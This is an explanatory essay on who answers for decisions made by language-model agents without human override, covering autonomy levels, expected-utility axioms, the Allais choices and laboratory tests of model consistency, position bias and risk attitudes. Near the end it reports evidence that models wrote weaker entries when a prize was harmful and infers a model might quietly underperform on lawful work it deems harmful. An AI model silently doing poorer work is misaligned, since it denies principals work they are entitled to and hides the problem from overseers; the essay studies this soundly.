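# Accountability when language models make negotiation, triage and public policy decisions without human override

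## Decisions without a human override, expected utility and accountability

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language, chooses and carries out actions such as sending an email, placing an order, agreeing a contract or cancelling a payment. Companies have used these agents to bargain over prices, and language models have also been used in decisions about medical care and public money. In some of these uses, nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect. When the decision turns out badly, it is often unclear who must explain it, put it right and perhaps pay for the damage.

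An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. The developer is the organisation that trains and supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation or person that sets it up for a particular task. One body can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a hospital that sets up an agent to buy its own supplies is both deployer and principal. Human override is a person's practical ability to stop, change or reverse a decision in time to affect the outcome.

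Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and find that it persists among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes that a model directs its own processes and tool use. A program that looks up one fact on request and a program that pursues a goal for a week can both be called agents. For accountability, the important distinction is between a model whose output has no effect until a person acts on it and a model whose output takes effect by itself.

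### Four arrangements

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers make. A model's capability therefore does not determine how much room a person has to intervene. Developers may let an agent that can only call a calculator run all day unsupervised, but require a far more capable one to ask before every step. If autonomy is a design choice, whoever made that choice is an obvious place to start when a decision goes wrong.

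Take one agent and one task, restocking a hospital's drugs, and vary only the role of the hospital's buyer.

In the first arrangement, the model advises. It compares three suppliers and recommends one, but no order is placed unless the buyer places it herself.

In the second, a person approves each action. The agent fills in the order form, and the order is sent only when the buyer clicks a button.

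In the third, a person watches and can intervene. The agent places orders all day, but each order waits an hour before it binds the hospital, and the buyer can cancel it from her screen during that hour.

In the fourth, nobody can intervene in time. The agent negotiates with the suppliers' software, the contract becomes binding within seconds, and the buyer learns of it the next morning.

The last two can look identical to the buyer, since she sees the same screen in both. They differ in how much time there is before the harm occurs, not before the contract is signed. If a contract is signed in one second but can be cancelled without charge for a week, the buyer still has an override, provided she reads her messages and the patients can wait. She has no override when nobody has the authority to reverse the decision, even if it is made slowly.

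*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces engineers' decades-long practice of grading automation from a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines to the levels now used for self-driving cars. It then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named after the user's role. An operator directs everything, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, a consultant gives advice while the agent leads, an approver gives permission in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. The scale fits the four arrangements only loosely in two places. An "approver" sees only the acts that somebody marked as risky in advance, so most acts pass unseen and the role is closer to watching than to approving each act. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent can have an approver for every step and still have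 no human override.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, offers a closer match. It has four levels: systems that only assist, systems that need a person's confirmation to complete a task, systems whose automatic decisions a person can afterwards correct or override, and "human-out-of-the-loop" systems. These levels describe a system's design, which the people using it do not always understand. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to take over. A buyer who does not know she can use the hour to intervene is in practice at the fourth level, even if the manual places her at another.

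### Expected utility and its axioms

To call a decision bad, one needs a standard. The usual one in economics and philosophy is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. For an option L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u, the utility function, gives each outcome a number for how much the chooser values it. The theory's advice is to take the option with the highest total.

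Suppose the hospital can buy a drug from a cheap supplier that sometimes delivers late or from an expensive one that is always on time. Late delivery scores 0 and cheap delivery on time scores 100. To score the expensive supplier, we ask the buyer how likely the cheap supplier would have to be to deliver on time for her to consider the two equally good. If she answers 92%, the expensive supplier scores 92. A cheap supplier that is on time 90% of the time has an expected utility of 90, so the expensive supplier is the better choice, but the cheap one would be better if it were on time 95% of the time.

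That method assumes that the buyer weighs chances as the formula does. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this works if a set of preferences meets four conditions, or axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out these axioms and the standard doubts about each.

Completeness means that, for any two options, the chooser ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Most philosophers think of a preference as a mental judgment, which leaves completeness open to doubt, because a person may have no view on how two very different goods compare. Many economists infer preferences directly from choices. Completeness then holds almost automatically, since a chooser who must choose will choose something. This approach suits language-model agents better because it requires no theory of what, if anything, a model wants.

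Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The classic defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a chooser is willing to swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, swaps her way to C, and then pays five dollars to get A back. She is now five dollars poorer with nothing gained, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

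Continuity means that if B is better than A and worse than C, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that however bad A is, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for the chance to get C instead of B. Many people deny this about their own death and say they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for ten dollars. But the same people cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small risk of being killed.

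Independence means that your preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third option. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, gives the example of a coin toss that decides whether you travel to Freedonia or to Sylvania. Someone offers to add spending money if it is Freedonia. If you prefer that trip with the money to the trip without it, you should also prefer the coin toss with the offer, because the Sylvania outcome is the same either way and should not affect your preference.

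Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the chooser can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The theorem does not restrict what the function may favour, so a chooser who values late deliveries above everything else can satisfy all four axioms.

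### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many sensible people violate the independence axiom. The choices can be illustrated with a lottery that has a hundred numbered tickets, one drawn at random, and prizes in dollars.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
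| B | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Option A pays 1 million for certain. B offers a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C offers an 11% chance of 1 million, D offers a 10% chance of 5 million, and both otherwise pay nothing. Most people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a sure million. Most choose D over C because the odds are nearly the same and the prize is five times larger.

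Now look for a utility function that produces both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

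The two results contradict each other, so no utilities can fit both choices, however cautious the chooser is and however little she values the fifth million. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, with amounts in millions, choosing A requires u(5) to be less than 1.1, while choosing D requires it to be more than 1.1.

In the table, A and C are identical except in the last column, as are B and D. Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, that column should therefore not affect which option people prefer, but for most people it does.

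### Two senses of "violation"

People who write that an AI system "violates expected utility" can mean two quite different things.

One is inconsistency, a pattern of choices that no single utility function could produce. The Allais choices and the cycle behind the money pump are examples. Inconsistency can be detected from the choices alone, without knowing what anyone wanted. But it takes more than one choice, because picking A over B is fine by itself, and so is picking D over C.

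The other is loss to the principal, which is the gap between what the agent obtained and the best it could have obtained, judged by the principal's own values. A single decision can reveal such a loss without the help of a theorem. If the hospital's agent pays 900 dollars for a drug on sale at 600 on the same terms, the loss is 300 dollars. But measuring the loss requires knowing what the principal values and which options were really open, and in a negotiation neither may be on record.

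An agent can be perfectly consistent and still do great damage. Suppose the deployer instructs the hospital's agent to minimise spending and forgets to mention expiry dates. The agent consistently ranks offers by price and fills the store with drugs that will expire within the month. Its choices fit a utility function, though the wrong one. The theory does not class these choices as irrational because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, decision theory of this kind is a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

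An agent can also be inconsistent without causing harm. Suppose it chooses the first of three identical brands of saline over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. If the prices are equal and switching is free, the hospital loses nothing. It starts losing money when a supplier notices the pattern and charges for each swap. Inconsistency is therefore better treated as a warning than as a harm in itself, and how seriously to take the warning depends on who the other party to the deal is.

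Both senses also concern only the agent's choices and the principal's interests, though a decision often hurts other people. An agent that works for a landlord may choose consistently and get the landlord the best rent in the city by misleading a tenant. The harm to the tenant would not count as a violation in either sense.

### Whether expected utility is the right standard

One objection to deciding by expected utility is that rights limit what anyone may trade away. If it is wrong to kill an innocent person whatever else is at stake, then a rule that adds up weighted outcomes looks like the wrong kind of rule, since a large enough gain elsewhere will always outweigh the death. The objection also applies when much less is at stake. Suppose an agency owes a claimant a hearing before it stops a benefit. An agent that rejects hearings because they cost more than the expected savings is using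 the wrong test, since the claimant is owed a hearing regardless of the savings.

Defenders of expected utility theory can reasonably reply that utility need not measure money or pleasure, and that an outcome's description can include how it came about. "Benefit stopped after a hearing" and "benefit stopped without one" are then different outcomes, and the utility function can rank the second far below the first. This accommodates much of ordinary morality, but it does not easily produce an absolute prohibition, because a large enough saving will outweigh even a very low utility. One can instead rank every option that violates the right below every option that respects it, but that breaks the continuity axiom and causes problems under risk. For example, nearly every act carries some tiny chance of killing an innocent person, so an absolute ban on such killing would make those tiny chances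 decide every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that the problem may lie with the moral theories, which need an account of how to rank acts under risk.

That seems fair for prohibitions on causing harm, but it has less force against procedural rights, which matter a great deal in public decisions. An office either hears the claimant before deciding or does not, so there is seldom a small probability of a violation to consider. For such rights, it is simpler to remove the forbidden options before calculating expected utility.

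With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, anyone can make any pattern of choice consistent. The Allais chooser can say that getting nothing from B, after turning down a sure million, is "nothing plus regret" and so a different outcome from getting nothing from D. That may be true. But a deployer who can describe the outcomes after seeing what its agent did can always claim that the agent chose consistently. Anyone who wants to use consistency as a test has to settle the descriptions before seeing the choices.

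The other objection denies that the Allais choices are a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for caution. In her example, Alice and Bob both prefer a sure 50 dollars to a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but prefers to be sure of getting 50. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by supposing that extra money matters less and less to them, which is false of Bob. He cares about how the possible outcomes are spread across the whole gamble. In Buchak's view, a person pursuing her ends must settle how much she values each outcome, how likely each one is, and how far she will risk something worse for a chance of something better, but the standard theory fixes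 the third for everybody.

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, lets the weight given to a possible gain depend on the chooser's attitude to risk. Take a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂ that has probability p. Its expected utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus the possible gain in utility times its probability, u(x₁) + p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where the function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. For a cautious chooser, r reduces small probabilities by a larger proportion than large ones. With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that better outcome.

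A single utility function and a single attitude to risk then yield both Allais choices. For illustration, let r(p) be p squared, and let the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 0.99² × 1 for the step up to a million plus 0.10² × 1 for the step up to 5 million, or 0.9901 in total, so A is preferred. Option C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and option D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so D is preferred.

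If Buchak is right, a principal may reasonably want an agent that protects a guaranteed minimum. An agent that maximises the average would then fail to follow that principal's preferences, even if it satisfied every axiom of expected utility theory. This matters in practice because *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models which reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains when the task has no explicit instructions.

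Gustafsson has a good argument that Buchak is wrong. Using the letters above, suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, you choose between B and a version of A with every prize reduced by a dollar. On tails, you choose between C and a version of D reduced in the same way. If you have the Allais preferences, and they are strong enough that a dollar doesn't reverse them, you choose the reduced A on heads and the reduced D on tails. Before the toss, this gives you a 50% chance of 1 million, a 5% chance of 5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, less a dollar in every case. Choosing B on heads and C on tails would have given you the same chances without losing the dollar, so your preferences have led you through a series of reasonable choices to a needless loss.

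You could avoid this problem by settling on B and C before the toss and sticking to the plan. But then on heads you would take B while preferring A, and Gustafsson considers acting against your own preference irrational too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), problems with sequences of choices are the most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's, and defenders of these theories either deny that the problems arise or accept them as harmless. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) addresses a related objection about Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

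The dispute is about whether a preference is irrational merely because it could lead to such a loss in some possible situation. Gustafsson holds that rational preferences could not do so in any situation, however contrived. Someone judging a deployer is concerned only with whether the agent will face that situation. An agent that makes ten thousand purchases a month may well face it, or a counterparty may arrange it, and somebody should then have foreseen the principal's loss. A single irreversible decision about one patient has no other branch to trade against, and preferring the option with the better worst case seems hard to fault there.

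### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Finding that a decision was bad does not settle who answers for it. That question involves three ideas that are easily confused. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise for what happened, which usually depends on what they controlled and what they knew or should have known. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, be judged for it and bear consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

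Accountability, liability and blame often occur separately, and did so long before software existed. A minister may have to explain an official's error to parliament, and even resign over it, without having met the official or deserving much blame. An employer may be liable for damage that a careless driver does on company business, even if the employer is not personally at fault. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody deserves blame but owes no one compensation.

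In the hospital example, suppose the agent cancels a standing order for an antibiotic to save money, and patients go without it. A manager had previously switched off the approval step because it took too much staff time. If the manager knew what the agent could cancel, the manager bears a good share of the moral responsibility. The hospital's director, who may never have heard of the agent, still has to account for the shortage to the board and the regulator. The hospital itself may owe the patients money whether or not anyone in it deserves blame.

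Five candidates for accountability recur in such cases, and they differ in what they could have done and when. The developer shaped the model's default behavior and the warnings that came with it, usually without knowing the particular task. The deployer chose the task, wrote the instructions, supplied the passwords and picked one of the four arrangements. This gave the deployer a great deal of control, nearly all of it exercised before the harmful decision. The principal set the aim and receives the benefit. Sometimes the principal is also the deployer, and sometimes it is a private customer who pressed "accept" with very little understanding.

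The supervising employee tends to be blamed because they are closest to the decision in time. Whether the blame is fair depends on their ability to override the model. Where the model only advises, or where a person approves each act, the employee could have refused, though one with two hundred approvals to finish in a morning had less opportunity to consider each one. An employee who only reads the log the next day had no chance to refuse. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work, partly because leaving the user out can easily lead to disputes over accountability and to legal trouble.

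A public official's position differs from the other four because the people affected did not choose to deal with the agent and usually cannot go elsewhere. They can ask for reasons, and "the system decided" is not a reason. An official who cannot say why one application succeeded and a matching one failed has not met the duty to explain, even if total spending came out exactly as planned. Inconsistency matters more here than in the hospital's purchase of saline because officials owe the public like treatment of like cases.

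The agent is not on the list because it has no money of its own and no job to lose. Some philosophers argue that in some cases none of the five people or bodies can fairly be blamed either, which they call a responsibility gap. Even if they are right about blame, someone could still be required to explain the decision or pay for the harm.

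## Laboratory tests of whether language models choose consistently

Researchers can check a model's choices for inconsistency before a deployer gives it a budget or a caseload. They have tested choices about investments, moral wrongs and physical danger. In these experiments, a model "prefers" whichever option it picks more often.

### How a preference test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the hospital's purchasing agent weighs price against reliability. She writes descriptions of forty suppliers and shows them to the model two at a time, labelled A and B, and the model must reply with one letter. Each question starts a fresh session, so the model cannot see its earlier answers and make the new ones match.

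A single reply is weak evidence of what a language model usually chooses, because models pick their words partly at random. At each step the model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next word or fragment. A researcher can ask the same question twenty times and count how often each reply occurs. If the developer reveals the probabilities, she can read them directly and ask only once.

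She also has to ask every question again with the two suppliers swapped, since many models tend to pick the option in a particular position on the list. Suppose the log odds of A over B (the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) are 3 when the reliable supplier is A and −1 after the swap. The model is still more likely to choose the reliable supplier, now B, but by a smaller margin. Half the difference between the two figures, 2, is the effect of the suppliers themselves, and half their sum, 1, is the effect of being listed first.

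Next she looks for a utility function that could have produced the replies. A common version assumes that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(A) − u(B)])

Under this formula, the model picks each of two equally valued options half the time, and picks an option whose utility is higher by 2 about 88% of the time. A computer searches for the utilities that best match the replies. The researcher then uses those utilities to predict which option the model chooses in pairs left out of the fit, where guessing would be right half the time.

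### Twelve models and a choice of investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models from six developers many choices between investment portfolios. The prompt stated each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The models had to answer without reasoning first. Language models turn scores into probabilities using the same formula that the economist Daniel McFadden proposed in the 1970s to describe human choices. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from her behavior, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of seven models directly because the developers had published those models in full.

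They checked six conditions, each with a top score of 1.

| Condition | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model replies with one of the options offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical options have equal odds | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk has the better odds | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one option gradually improves, the model passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
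| Transitivity | Choices among three options do not form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The score covers only sets of three options in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a model that made the third choice at random would score 0.5. A money pump requires cyclic preferences, and most of these models produced few cycles.

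The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the hospital's agent picks the cheap supplier over the reliable one with odds of two to one. If a third supplier appears that is more expensive and slower than both, the odds between the first two should stay at two to one. The score for one comparison is 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds. Llama 3.1 8B's average score of 0.920 corresponds to odds that shift by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4's average of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15.

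Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns menus, where a third option is merely added to the list, whereas the similarly named independence axiom of expected utility theory concerns options mixed into gambles. Someone with the Allais preferences violates the axiom, yet may choose the sure million over the gamble whatever else is on offer. Buchanan and Foster's version of the condition is strict because it requires the odds to stay the same, not only the favorite. A model can therefore fail it while favoring the same portfolio throughout. But because the model draws its answer at random, different odds still change the mix of purchases over a thousand orders, and a supplier could try to shift that mix by listing a deliberately bad third offer.

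The scores also depend on how strong a model's preferences are. When they are strong, the formula turns a small disturbance in the model's utilities into a large change in odds. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the twelve models and the weakest preferences, while Gemma 4 had the worst score and the strongest preferences. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama to have the same attitude to risk but different strengths of preference, the score fell from 0.948 to 0.496 as the strength quadrupled. The score is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is safer to deploy.

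Buchanan and Foster call this condition the weakest of the six, although eleven of the twelve models scored even lower on reflexivity. They discount the reflexivity failures because picking the first of two identical portfolios does no harm. That is hard to accept, because their appendix shows that position also decided some choices between portfolios that differed. In those cases, the seven published models chose the same letter after the portfolios had swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of cases when a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good. Purchasing consists largely of trade-offs like those in the 14% group, where the order of the list can leave the principal worse off.

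### A default attitude to risk

All twelve models were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster scored a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Their estimates ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. To see what the gap means, compare a portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15 and one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35. With Qwen's β they score 5.2 and 7.8, so the riskier one wins. With Ministral's they score 3.0 and −3.6, so the safer one does. Two deployers could write identical instructions and get opposite investments because they bought from different developers.

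However, a model's β can change with the format of the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same numbers as a compact table, Llama 3.1 8B's estimate dropped from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost indifference to risk. Ministral's fell to 0.0043, in the middle of the group. A deployer who measures an agent's caution with one prompt therefore can't assume that the result holds for another.

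A principal does not have to accept the model's default. Buchanan and Foster further trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.00009 and 0.0046 on menus held out of training. The training also nearly eliminated the bias towards one position. It worked for portfolios described by two numbers, but nobody knows whether it would work for choosing suppliers or ranking grant applications.

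### Reasoning first, and playing for points

Most agents now reason before they act, which could make them more consistent. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise expected gains. They also tested several families of models on all four axioms of expected utility theory, including independence, and found that models satisfied the axioms more often with reasoning switched on. They conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality and should not be used in economic settings.

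The researchers then tested one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely with choices between a sure sum and a gamble. It switched between them almost exactly where their expected values were equal. It also weighted stated probabilities almost correctly and showed little sign of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. However, it nearly always chose a known 50% chance over a gamble with unknown odds. The contrast with the twelve risk-averse models suggests that turning reasoning on can change how much risk an agent takes as well as how consistently it chooses, though the models and tasks differed.

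Buchanan and Foster got less encouraging results about reasoning when they asked four small models to explain themselves before choosing, which is not the same as training a model to reason at length. The bias towards one list position grew in all four models, and in one it switched direction. Dividing their estimate of the bias by their estimate of how much the model values return expresses the bias in percentage points of expected return. For Gemma 2 9B, being listed first was worth about 2.9 points without an explanation and about 8.2 with one. A fluent explanation of a choice is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons produced it.

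These experiments mostly did not set a goal. When researchers set one, they can measure how much the principal loses as well as how inconsistent the choices are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, told five models and 360 people to score as many points as they could in one of three classic psychological tests, with 120 people on each. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player picks from four decks, two of which give large gains on each pick but lose points in the long run. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a player sees how many of ten boxes are red and how many are blue, guesses which color hides a coin and bets between 5% and 95% of the points. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player matches cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice.

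The table gives the difference between each model's average score and the human average, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Positive numbers mean the model did better.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa (unknown odds) | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Cambridge (known odds) | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wisconsin (changing rule) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

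The models did significantly better than people in twelve of the fifteen comparisons. In ten of those, the effect size exceeded 0.8, which psychologists usually call large. The two smaller gains were Claude's on the Cambridge task and GPT-4o's on the Wisconsin task. GPT-4o's result on the Cambridge task and DeepSeek's on the Wisconsin task did not differ significantly from the human results. Gemini did clearly worse than people on the Cambridge task because it staked too little.

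In the Cambridge task, "near-optimal" means only close to the highest expected score, which comes from staking 95% on the more likely color every time. With six red boxes and four blue, a player who has 100 points and stakes 95 on red ends with 195 points six times in ten and with 5 points four times in ten. The average is 119, but few hospital treasurers would accept the risk. DeepSeek and o4-mini staked about 90% whatever the odds, while people staked about a quarter when the odds were close and more as they improved. By Buchak's standard, the people may have had reasonable aims that the points did not measure.

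After the card-sorting rule changed, every model except DeepSeek erred mostly by sticking to the old rule, while people's errors were mostly random. An agent that sticks to old rules would do well until a supplier or regulator changed the terms, and would then tend to repeat the same mistake.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Public and medical decisions seldom come with a points system. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), which made 21 pairs. They presented each pair at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving twelve sets of choices for each model and sixty in all. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with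 reasoning switched off.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a weak order, meaning that one ranking of the seven principles matched the model's leaning, however slight, on every pair. Only 8 sets met the strict requirement that the model follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's choices fitted a ranking in 9 of its 12 sets but never met the strict requirement.

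Wasson and colleagues also considered a more charitable explanation, that a model serving people with different moral views might draw on a different transitive ranking each time. Its choices could then look cyclical overall. If a model rates x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x, each 60% of the time, no single ranking fits its choices, but a mixture of rankings does. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture.

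The transitivity scores above 0.95 for money and the 36 out of 60 for moral choices measure different things. Buchanan and Foster scored each group of three portfolios separately, whereas a moral choice set passed only if all 35 possible groups of three principles were free of cycles. A model that got 98.5% of these groups right, with its errors scattered independently, would pass only about 59% of such sets. Answering the 21 questions at random would produce a single ranking about once in 400 attempts, so the models' moral choices are much more consistent than chance.

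A model's ranking of the seven wrongs often changes when the two situations in each question swap places. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model at each level of severity, and the ranking or the pattern of violations differed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad. People's moral judgments also shift with the order of the cases, and it is unsettled whether models' judgments shift more.

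Averaging each model's twelve sets of choices hid all of this. In the averages, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people rank them. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its twelve separate sets did.

The order of presentation also bears on the results for money, because Buchanan and Foster averaged the two orders before they tested transitivity. Averaging is a sound way to isolate how a model evaluates the portfolios, but a deployed agent reads a list once, in one order, so nothing cancels the bias. This difference in method may explain some of the apparent gap between the results for money and those for morals. The questions themselves probably explain another part, since a 12% return is plainly higher than a 6% return, but no such scale exists for comparing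 disloyalty with unfairness.

The instability is serious for a public office even if every ranking is defensible. If an agent must decide which of two claimants has suffered the greater wrong, the order of the files could determine its answer. The office would then have treated similar cases differently without being able to give a reason.

### Choices that do not become motives

A model whose choices fit a utility function might also work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, which included saving a thousand people of one nationality, saving sixty giant pandas and adopting a particular policy. Utilities fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4%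 of the rest, with a range of 88.9% to 100% across combinations of model and type of outcome.

They then set the models writing tasks framed as a competition: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the promises. Entries written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

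The panel could tell good work from bad, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged the model to do its best. The models also responded to what the prize money would fund. When the prize was something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries from a competition with no named prize, so the models were not ignoring the prizes as fictions.

The finding is reassuring for deployers who use a model for jobs such as translation. A model that ranks the lives of one nationality above another's in a choice test will not necessarily slant its translations to help that nationality. The finding is irrelevant when the job is to choose between people or projects, such as sorting grants, because the ranking can affect those decisions directly. The result for harmful prizes suggests that a model might also do poorer work, without refusing the task, if it classifies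 a principal's lawful purpose as harmful. The principal would then have no refusal to alert them to the problem.

### How a persona changes risk-taking

Deployers often begin an agent's instructions with a persona, a short description of the character it should adopt. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested how a persona affects risk-taking in one model, Llama-3.3-70B, in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*. The agent chose one of nine locations in which to forage. Each location farther out offered a larger reward and a greater chance that a predator would catch the agent.

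| Persona | Average location (1–9) | Caught | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to risk | 3.11 | 14.5% | 7.70 |
| Neutral | 4.45 | 26.6% | 12.09 |
| Risk-seeking | 7.18 | 58.1% | 14.68 |

A few lines of text quadrupled the rate at which predators caught agents. They also raised the average reward, so a deployer who looked only at the reward would have thought the change was an improvement. Pairing agents reduced the effect. When two agents foraged at the midpoint of their choices, predators caught pairs of risk-seeking agents in 56.0% of rounds and pairs of one risk-seeking and one risk-averse agent in 41.7%.

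In Okada and colleagues' experiment, the personas stated outright whether the agent meant to seek or avoid risk, and the model largely followed them. This supports a narrower claim than their warning that seemingly minor changes to a persona could make an agent dangerously bold. Tak and colleagues come closer to showing an accidental effect, because their prompts described an emotion instead of a policy on risk. With even mild fear, Qwen3-4B refused every gamble, including very favorable ones, and with anger it gambled more even when the sure sum was worth more. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o various ages, ethnicities and attitudes to risk, its patterns of choice stayed broadly the same. However, that check mainly concerned which color it chose and whether its stakes followed the odds, so how boldly it bet overall could still have changed.

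Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, changed the risk-taking of a small model, Gemma-2-9B, without changing its instructions. They measured its attitude to risk with 3,000 choices between gambles and identified the matching pattern of internal activity. Adding or subtracting that pattern while the model ran made its choices more or less risky. An investigator who read only an agent's prompts and replies could find a persona it had been given, but not the cause of a change made this way.

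### What a deployer could foresee

Based on these experiments, a deployer can expect an agent to choose well when one option is clearly better and to be unreliable when the options are close. In close cases, the order of the options, the wording or an extra bad offer may change the answer. One inexpensive check is to run each decision twice with the order of the options swapped, and send a person every case in which the answer changes. This finds the cases where the model has no settled preference, but not those where it is consistently wrong. The deployer can also expect the agent to have some attitude to risk, whether or not anyone chose it, and can test that attitude using the agent's actual instructions, including any persona.

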